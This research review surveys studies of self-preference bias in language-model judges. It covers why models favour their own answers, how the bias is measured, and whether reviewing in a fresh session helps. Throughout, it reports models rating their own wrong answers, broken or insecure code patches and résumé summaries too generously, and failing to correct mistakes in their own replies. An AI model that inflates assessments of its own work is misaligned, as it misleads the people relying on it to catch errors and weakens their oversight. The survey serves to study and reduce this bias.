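Roytburg and colleagues relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better, and some of the groups they compared were small, with 59 to 173 examples. Their rerun tested the models' ordinary preferences and didn't repeat the fine-tuning, but it means the fine-tuning experiment may have created a preference that these models had little of before. The control didn't remove the effect everywhere. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B was still 23 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

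### Shared standards

Training gives a model habits about what a good answer looks like, such as how much to qualify a claim, how long to make the answer and what evidence to offer. The model follows these habits when it writes and may reward them when it grades. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, someone asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 gave its list straight away. Neither reply contained an obvious mistake. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that a model with firm rules about how to answer may use them to decide between replies of similar quality.

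This explanation fits recent results from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all the answers with the source of each hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The models ranked the answers using five criteria. When Ansari and colleagues removed these criteria for a sample of questions, the difference was 1.26 places, so the preference doesn't depend on each model interpreting the criteria in favor of its own answers.

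Taste and familiarity are hard to separate because the answer that best suits a model's habits is usually also the one it finds most predictable. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing the bias by changing the style of the answers or the data used in the later stages of training, but either change could affect both causes. It is also less clear that shared taste should count as an error. If a question has no single right answer, a grader whose taste differs from that of other judges isn't necessarily wrong, but its approval of its own work adds very little because the generator was already writing to that taste.

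### Telling the causes apart

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the author but keeps the rest of the answer as similar as possible.

| Explanation | The grader should be just as lenient towards | Changing only the author label should |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | another model's answer with the same mistake | change nothing |
| Familiarity | another model's answer that is equally predictable | change nothing |
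| Shared standards | another model's answer written to the same taste | change nothing |
| Self-recognition | any answer that it takes for its own | change the grade |

Labels saying who produced a piece of work change the grade a model gives it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and then grade the resulting sets. The models wrote no text, so they could not be identified by their style. A set scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model". Who had actually chosen the set made almost no difference. Familiarity and taste can't explain the effect of the label, since the content was identical. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals,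 the "own" label raised novelty scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores, so the effect isn't simply flattery either.

But a label identifies the author, so this doesn't show that a grader works out who wrote an answer without one. Different kinds of label also have different effects. When Ansari and colleagues added the models' names to the medical answers, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, possibly because a model can't always identify itself by its exact name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. An answer's position in the conversation can also indicate who wrote it.

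Without labels, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference once they accounted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge graded. This counts against shared standards as an explanation. Each model had selected story elements for their usefulness, so it should have graded its own sets higher if it applied the same standard, though the grading criteria differed somewhat and included originality and coherence. The researchers also count the result against familiarity, because the sets carried a pattern that let a simple classifier pick the right model out of ten about half the time. That argument is weaker because every model used the same prewritten sentences, and earlier studies had linked the bias to the predictability of wording.

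The models in the medical study wrote whole answers and clearly favoured their own, while the models in the other study only chose answers from a list and did not. This suggests, but only tentatively, that much of the preference in blind tests comes from how models write their answers, because the two studies also differ in many other ways.

Pombal and colleagues tested familiarity and recognition on the same data, using nine open models as graders. Even among the quarter of texts that each grader found most predictable, graders were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. They showed no clear excess leniency toward their own output on tests of instruction-following and medical advice. The researchers also asked the graders which texts they had written. Compared with failing code from unrelated models, graders were 1.88 times as likely to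 pass their own when they recognised it, and 0.72 times as likely when they didn't. This is what we would expect if self-recognition caused the bias, but the influence might run the other way, because a grader may claim code as its own when the code looks right to it.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, correlated errors are the best-supported explanation. Roytburg and colleagues found that only about a tenth of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments remained after their control, and they got similar results when they used only answers that made the same mistake as the grader's own. Familiarity probably explains part of what is left, at least between model families. Telling a grader that it wrote something can clearly change its grade, but the evidence that graders recognise their own work without being told, and favour it for that reason, is weaker now than it looked in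 2024.

### Changing the preference inside the model

Researchers can also try to change the preference directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If the activations differ consistently between two kinds of behaviour, researchers can average them for each kind and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a steering vector, and adding it to the activations during a later run pushes the model towards one of the behaviours.

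Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model compared its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families voted on which summary was better, so the researchers could tell when Llama's preference for its own was unjustified. The researchers built some vectors by averaging activations and others by optimising them directly. Three of the four vectors they report reversed 97% of the unjustified choices. Fine-tuning reversed 49%, and a prompt that warned the model about self-preference reversed none. In earlier tests, a different vector increased the preference, and Llama switched to its own summary in about 85% of the cases where it had previously chosen GPT-3.5's.

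One of the vectors that reversed 97% of the unjustified choices also reversed about half of the choices that the outside judges agreed with. In some of these cases, Llama had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's summary but switched to its own. A vector that only reduced self-preference wouldn't do that, so this one probably disturbed the model's judgement more generally. Barzdukas and colleagues also note that the order of the summaries influenced the model's choices and may have affected their results.

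The experiment shows that the preference depends on something inside the model that people can change. It also shows that the preference doesn't require author labels, since vectors built without them worked at least as well as vectors built with them. But the researchers built their vectors from biased and unbiased choices, which could differ in familiarity, recognition or taste. A more direct test of self-recognition would be to build a vector from the model's answers about who wrote a text and check whether adding it changes the grades.

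## How is the bias separated from real quality, and how large is it?

Suppose a model compares 100 of its own answers with another model's and prefers its own 70 times. It has shown no bias if its answers really are better in those 70 pairs, but if they are better in only 50, it has favoured itself at least 20 times too often. The count is the same in both cases, so measuring self-preference requires separate evidence of how good the answers are. Researchers have used answer keys, other models, human ratings and pairs of equally good answers, and each has problems. Much of the bias that early studies reported came from graders that couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, and some models rate their own work too low. But better measurement still finds bias. When eight models from 2026 ranked medical answers, they placed their own about one place too high in a list of eight.

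### Tasks with a right answer

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a grader chose the better of two answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, exam questions and short programming tasks. Each grader saw every pair twice, with the order reversed. When exactly one answer in a pair was right, the researchers classed a grader's choice of its own answer as justified if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

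Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model in the test, chose its own solution to a maths problem, that solution was correct 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on the maths problems and 73% on the exam questions.

Both results can be true because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of answers, and its own answer is the right one in 90 of them. It chooses its own answer in 89 of those 90 pairs, and also in 8 of the 10 pairs where its answer is wrong. Then 92% of its choices in its own favour are justified (89 of 97), but it misses 80% of its own errors (8 of 10). The 80% figure is the one that matters when people use self-grading to catch mistakes.

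That figure may reflect a lack of ability rather than bias, though, because a model that got a maths problem wrong is probably a poor judge of any solution to it. The model might have chosen the wrong solution just as often if another model had written it, and Chen and colleagues had no comparison that would test this.

### Other models and people as the standard

For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* replaces the answer key with a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The panel's majority verdict serves as the paper's "gold judgement". The DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a grader picks its own answer minus the share in which the panel picks that grader's answer.

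Subtracting the panel's win rate from the win rate a model gives itself can reverse which of two models looks more biased. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B judged their answers against each other's, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama gave itself 50.0%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5% and Llama 45.5%, so Qwen's score is −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5.

The panel is itself made of language models, and it agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample. A grader that is right when the panel is wrong can look biased. There is also a less obvious problem, which becomes visible if we split the score into two parts, as Roytburg and colleagues do:

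$$\text{bias} = (1-q)\,h - q\,m$$

Here *q* is the share of comparisons that the grader's own answer deserves to win. The grader wrongly chooses its own answer in a share *h* of the comparisons that answer should lose, and wrongly rejects it in a share *m* of those it should win. The two kinds of mistake can cancel out, so the score can be near zero even when the grader judges its own work poorly.

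A grader that guesses can get a high bias score. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, its score is 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5, or 42 points. *Beyond the Surface* reports a similar score, 41.7 points, for the smallest Qwen2.5 model when it compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. The paper concludes that larger models are less biased, but the smallest one may have been guessing.

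Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, trained annotators rated all 5,364 answers, and the same nine models graded them on the same scales. Subtracting the human rating from the model's grade would make any lenient grader look as if it favoured itself. The researchers therefore fitted an equation that allows for leniency. In simplified form it is

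$$\text{grade} = a_j + b_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}]$$

The term *a* describes how generous grader *j* is to all models, and *b* describes how closely its grades follow people's. The last two terms are bonuses that apply only to answers from the grader's own model or a related one. Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and the bonus for the grader's own answers is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both an answer from the grader and one from an unrelated model, the grader gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

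GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Two earlier Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly for adding information that wasn't in the source text. The GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average grades fell between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the choice of grader could determine which of the two ranked higher.

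The equation assumes that people and models otherwise reward the same things in an answer. If a grader rewards bullet points more than people do, and uses them often in its own answers, the equation counts the extra credit as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked answer length, which made almost no difference, but couldn't check every feature of style. Their annotators also disagreed fairly often about some of the qualities they rated, and any real difference between answers that people miss can be counted in the bonus.

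### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair grader would not keep choosing its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the model chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

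LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which is a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, which is a bias of −22.9 points. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models could judge quality, using pairs whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer in only 55% of these pairs, so its bias figure means very little.

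The method depends on the paired answers being equal in quality, which is doubtful. Two answers count as equal if their scores are within 0.25 of each other, but the two scoring models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed by more than that on about half of the individual answers. Three experts grouped answers by quality in a sample chosen to include many close cases, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels on about 80% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may underrate its own answers, or the scoring models may overrate them.

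The baseline probably doesn't remove a grader's general preferences about style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once for a win by one answer and once for a win by the other. The baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs in which the grader gives the same verdict in both orders. It corrects for graders whose verdicts change when the answers swap places, but not for a grader that prefers numbered lists and also writes them.

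### The same grader with someone else's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues tested directly whether a grader is biased or just a poor judge. For example, a grader's own fix for the messaging program might be `items[-n:]`, which fails when `n` is zero. The grader compares its fix with a correct one and gives its own a 60% chance of being better. The control replaces the grader's fix with a faulty one from another model, such as `items[len(items) - n:]`, which handles zero correctly but returns only two items from a list of three when `n` is five.

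If the grader gives its own faulty fix 60% and the other model's faulty fix 55%, it has trouble telling broken code from sound code, and authorship accounts for at most 5 points. If it gives the other model's fix only 20%, it favours its own by 40 points. Self-preference is measured as this difference, averaged over all the questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong or worse.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. It shrank the total to about a tenth and made about half of the individual results statistically insignificant. The table shows some of these results as the average probability, in percent, that the grader gave to an answer that should have lost.

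| Grader and task | Its own answer | Another model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended requests | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, maths | 28.3 | 30.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, exam questions | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
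| Qwen2.5-72B, programming | 25.8 | 15.5 | 10.3 |

The first row uses answers and gold judgements from *Beyond the Surface*, and it supports the suspicion about the smallest Qwen model. That model gave about 50% to losing answers no matter who wrote them, as random guessing would. The control also reverses the conclusion about size. On these open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no excess preference for their own losing answers, while the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed an excess of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. The larger models make fewer grading mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes depends on who wrote the answer.

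Self-preference remained clearest on the exam questions, where 7 of 11 models still showed a significant effect. Several models also still showed it on translation and on questions that test truthfulness, but most no longer did in maths. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B, 54%, rests on only 20 problems, because a strong model makes few errors to study. It is also well below the 86% that Chen and colleagues found for the same model and problem set. The two studies scored the choices differently, one by averaging probabilities and the other by counting verdicts.

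The control also weakens the case for having graders reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and less often still if they had been trained to reason at length. But when Roytburg and colleagues added ordinary step-by-step reasoning to their controlled test, the effect was inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more. Reasoning may make a grader more accurate without making it less partial to its own answers.

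The result does not show that self-grading is reliable, for two reasons. First, the matching guarantees only that both answers should have lost. One might still be more obviously wrong than the other, although stricter matching gave similar results. Second, and more importantly, the control explains why a grader prefers a bad answer but does not stop it from doing so. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong solutions with a probability of 54%. Of those 54 points, 34 had nothing to do with authorship, but that hardly matters to someone relying on the model's approval.

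### Eight models rank medical answers

The strongest evidence on recent models comes from the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, in which each of eight models ranked all eight answers to a question. Roytburg and colleagues kept the grader the same and changed the answer. Ansari and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed the grader. For the answer by model *j*, the bias is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

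where *r* is a place from 1 (best) to 8, and the first subscript shows which model did the ranking. If the seven other graders put an answer in fifth place on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is 3. An answer can move by at most seven places, so the average bias of 1.22 is about a sixth of the full range.

The table gives the average for each model. The last two columns are the study's own figures. The two columns of places are calculated from them, since a model's win rate against seven rivals determines its average place.

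| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other seven gave them | Bias | Rivals it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
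| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The win rate in the last column is the simplest measure of self-preference, but it is misleading because it also reflects the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 looks like the most biased model because it ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other graders also put its answers near the top, so Opus could have ranked them only about one place higher than the others did. The two Qwen models don't appear to favor themselves because they usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but the other graders ranked those answers even lower.

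The new measure has limits at both ends of the list. Opus's bias of 0.97 is almost the highest it could get, since no answer can rank above first, so we can't tell whether Opus is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol or just has better answers. At the other end, a grader that ranks partly at random moves every answer towards the middle of the list, so an answer that belongs in seventh place moves up. The Qwen biases of 0.32 and 0.73 could come from this randomness. It can't explain the results for Opus or Terra, whose answers would move down, or for Sol, whose answers were already near the middle.

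The models also marked the answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and these marks gave a different picture from the ranks. Terra marked its own answers an average of 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. We would expect this if Terra marked its own answers harshly and other models' answers even more harshly. Because graders can differ in harshness, their raw marks are hard to compare.

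The average bias hardly changed when the researchers removed the criteria or showed the models' names, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard. Without the criteria, all eight models except Qwen 3.8 27B still clearly favoured their own answers. The average bias varied little by medical specialty, from 0.91 places for radiology to 1.54 for family medicine. Two models from the same family together favoured the family's answers by 1.27 places, but this figure includes each model's preference for its own answers, so it doesn't show how much they favour each other's.

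Ansari and colleagues then had the eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with another model as the patient, and rank the transcripts. The average bias fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the consultation the graders saw. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best-ranked consultations after two turns and the worst after eight, and its win rate against the others fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its bias fell much less, from 0.62 to 0.41 places. Most of the change in its win rate therefore came from the quality of its consultations, which is another reason not to treat win rates as a measure of bias.

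Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished the blinded review by physicians, so the study can't yet show which graders ranked the answers correctly. Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers near the top because they contain sound medical points that the other seven models missed. If physicians agreed with Sol's ranking, most of its measured bias would be accurate grading.

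But the average bias across all eight models doesn't depend on what the physicians decide. Whatever the true order is, the places from 1 to 8 average 4.5. The models ranked their own answers at about 3.43 on average, which is about 1.07 places too high. The published figure of 1.22 is a little larger because each model that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. Random ranking would give an average of 4.5, so it can't explain the difference. The physicians' judgment can only change how much of the total bias is attributed to each model.

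The excess could still come from shared errors, because the study had no control like Roytburg and colleagues'. It also used only one answer per model for each question and one round of ranking. The result still matters for medical benchmarks, because the two largest biases in the study were in OpenAI's models, and these are the most common graders in such benchmarks, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

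### When the better work is a person's

Models also compare their work with people's. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Such cases can't be defended in the usual way, by saying that a strong model prefers its own answers because they are better. However, we can't tell from one organisation's tasks how common such cases are.

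*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, reports a larger experiment on older models. It used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own summary and the person's. Both summaries described the same candidate, and the instructions kept the length in the usual range. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, such as tone and sentence structure, the researchers found a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so at 82% a model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%.

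In simulated shortlisting across 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

It is less certain how much of this is self-preference, because a model may favour text written by language models in general. GPT-4o had one of the strongest biases against human summaries, at over 80%, but showed no consistent preference for its own summaries over other models'. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 69 points over Llama 3.3 70B's and by 28 points over GPT-4o's. A candidate evaluated by GPT-4o might therefore have gained nearly as much from using another company's model as from using GPT-4o.

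## Does it matter whether the model reviews in the same conversation or a new one?

It often matters, because self-attribution bias makes a grader more lenient towards an answer that appears in its own turn. The clearest evidence comes from code, where tests show which patches work. Starting a new conversation mainly helps by removing this leniency. It doesn't give the grader knowledge that the generator lacked, and it can take away information that the grader needs.

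### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. They chose reports that an older model had failed to fix, so that many of the new patches would be wrong too, and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. Models rated the patches in the same reply that contained them, in a later turn, or in a fresh context.

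To measure how well the ratings separate working patches from broken ones, the researchers used a figure called AUROC. Suppose we pick one patch that passes its tests and one that fails, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(r_{\text{pass}}>r_{\text{fail}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}}=r_{\text{fail}})$$

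GPT-5 rated its own patches more accurately in a fresh context than in the same conversation. Its AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for always rating the working patch higher, was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, it would therefore put about 1, 8 and 11 in the wrong order, respectively.

Reviewing in the same conversation raises the ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones, and this causes most of the damage. It may be partly because correct patches already score near the maximum in a fresh context, so their ratings can't rise much. If every rating rose by two points, AUROC would stay the same, and a developer could compensate by raising the approval threshold by two points. But if a broken patch goes from 5 to 8 while a sound one goes from 9 to 9.5, the two become harder to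 tell apart, and a threshold of 7 now approves both. In one setting, the bias also made models five times as likely to approve patches with security flaws.

All the models showed the bias in at least one test, though not in every test. But a fresh context probably won't bring a grader close to 0.99 on ordinary code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests, and none found more than 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Finding a particular problem is harder than giving a broken patch a low mark, and many of the broken patches in the experiment may have been easy to recognise.

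### Why position matters more than a label

Khullar and colleagues also kept the patch in a fresh context and changed only what the prompt said about its author. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the grader itself, another model or nobody as the author. This doesn't really conflict with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, which was also small.

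Khullar and colleagues suggest that writing an answer works like a commitment. Developers train models to behave consistently over a conversation, and a model that has just offered a patch as its solution would be inconsistent if it then called the patch broken. A model that is only told who wrote the patch has no earlier statement to contradict. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

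*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a similar reluctance outside code. Models answered a question, received advice and answered again. Seeing their first answer made them much less likely to change it. They changed it 17.2% of the time when it was visible and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden, though a change isn't always an improvement.

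In code review, the bias was much weaker when the researchers put another model's patch in the grader's assistant turn, so position alone doesn't explain it. Harsher wording in the fresh-context prompt doesn't explain it either, because that would have lowered the ratings of everyone's patches. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own work in some way. Familiarity might also explain the result, since a patch that the grader would have been unlikely to write may look out of place in its own turn.

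This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 in all three arrangements. A developer who tested a grader on a fixed set of another model's patches would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a new conversation, and would then use the grader on its own patches, where the follow-up question works less well.

Letting the model reason longer before it rated the security of code did not consistently change the bias, though the researchers tested this only on Claude Sonnet 4. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the one that had produced the code. The bias also appeared when the conversation no longer contained the reasoning behind the patch, so seeing the finished code in one of its own turns was enough to make the model lenient.

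### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical mistakes in a model's own reply and in a user's message. For example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the model's reply already reads "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model responds to it. The test has 286 very easy questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with real errors from language models.

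Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

On the very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, was therefore 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training. It can still be large in larger models, averaging about 49% for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with about 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

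Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which they reached the right answer.

| Questions | Mistake in own reply | Same, followed by "Wait" | Mistake in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| School maths | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Harder maths | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

Since "Wait" contains no information about the problem, the models must often have been able to correct the mistake already. Tsui attributes their failure to training data. In the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples written by reasoning models contained dozens. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

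He also looked for the cause inside two small models. He built a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations for mistakes in its own reply and for the same mistakes in a user's message. When he pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards the state it has for a user's message, it corrected 31% of the school maths errors in its own reply, up from 2%. So how the model represents whose turn it is influences whether it corrects a mistake. But "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

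### Doubt has a price

Every answer in Tsui's test is wrong, so a prompt that makes the model doubt itself can't do any harm there, as it could in real use, where many answers are right. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested four small open models on maths problems that they sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The models stated their confidence after each step. Their confidence still averaged between 95% and 99.9% at the first wrong step, so it was almost useless for finding mistakes.

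Theron then inserted a sentence after the wrong step to say that this step seemed to contain an error. The share of attempts that ended with the right answer rose from 13.4% to 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.0% to 43.0% for Phi-4. This requires someone to know where the mistake is. To find out what a false alarm costs, Theron changed the stated confidence after a step to 10% and told the models to re-examine their work whenever it was below 50%. Compared with a stated confidence of 95%, this raised Llama's success after wrong steps by 15.9 points, but lowered it after correct steps by 22.8 points. If a share *π* of the warnings fall on real mistakes, the warnings help only when

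$$\pi>\frac{22.8}{15.9+22.8}\approx 0.59$$

At least 59% of the warnings would therefore have to be justified for Llama, but only 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, which abandoned fewer correct steps. Adding "Wait" to every answer would fix some wrong answers, but it would also cause false rejections, with the model abandoning some right ones. We can't tell from Tsui's results which effect is larger.

Another reason not to apply the 64.5% to ordinary self-review is that nobody in Tsui's test asks the model to check anything. Its reply already looks finished, so it may stop there, whereas a user who asks "are you sure this is right?" prompts it to reconsider. Tsui also points out that he can't separate the effect of who wrote the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation, because he always changed both together.

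Tsui also tested small models on mistakes they had actually made. The models had corrected none of these while writing. When he moved the mistakes into a user's message, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so about nine in ten remained. Some of these problems were too hard for the models. On others, the models probably had the same misunderstanding both times, and changing the conversation doesn't remove such correlated errors.

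### What is known about reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot in Tsui's test, and some did slightly better with mistakes in their own replies than with a user's. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without its reasoning mode, recovered from 84.3% of the mistakes in its own reply with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 86.8%.

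This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that reasoning models still show self-attribution bias, because a model can be good at recovering from mistakes while it is answering and still grade its finished work too generously. Tsui tested the first ability. Khullar and colleagues tested the second by having models grade patches they had already finished, so the mistakes were ones that the models' own checking had missed.

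Reasoning models' activations may also contain information about their mistakes that their verdicts don't reflect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, and 0.85 for a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model. The models' stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong reasoning (4.55 out of 5) as for right reasoning (4.87). The classifier might partly be detecting hard problems rather than particular mistakes. Asking the models to correct themselves didn't draw on this information, so using it may take more than a new prompt.

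### A second review in a fresh session

Song compared whole reviews rather than ratings or single corrections. Each of the 30 texts in *Cross-Context Review* contained five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each text in four ways: in the session that had produced it, a second time in that session with its first review still visible, in a fresh session with only the text, and in a fresh session with the text and the original request. Song ran each kind of review three times.

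The score, F1, combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors that the review finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\text{matches}}{\text{problems reported}+\text{errors planted}}$$

A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything, because false alarms lower its precision. A typical fresh review reported 4.5 problems, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. Its F1 is therefore (2 × 1.4)/(4.5 + 5), or about 29%.

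| Review | Problems reported per text | Matches per text | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7 |

The fresh review clearly beat the second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but it didn't clearly beat a single review in that session (p = 0.26). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 28.6 and 27.1 about a quarter of the time. A fresh session therefore looks like the better place for a second review, but the experiment doesn't establish that a fresh review beats a single review in the original session.

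The first version of the paper claimed that fresh reviews beat every alternative and that the ranking was the same in all three runs. Song later re-examined the records and found that fresh reviews came first only in the first run. In the second, the single review in the same session did best. Song excluded that condition's third run because 92% of its descriptions of problems appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The excluded run had the condition's lowest score, so including it would have made the advantage of fresh reviews look reliable. Song also withdrew claims that fresh reviews were better for particular kinds of text and error.

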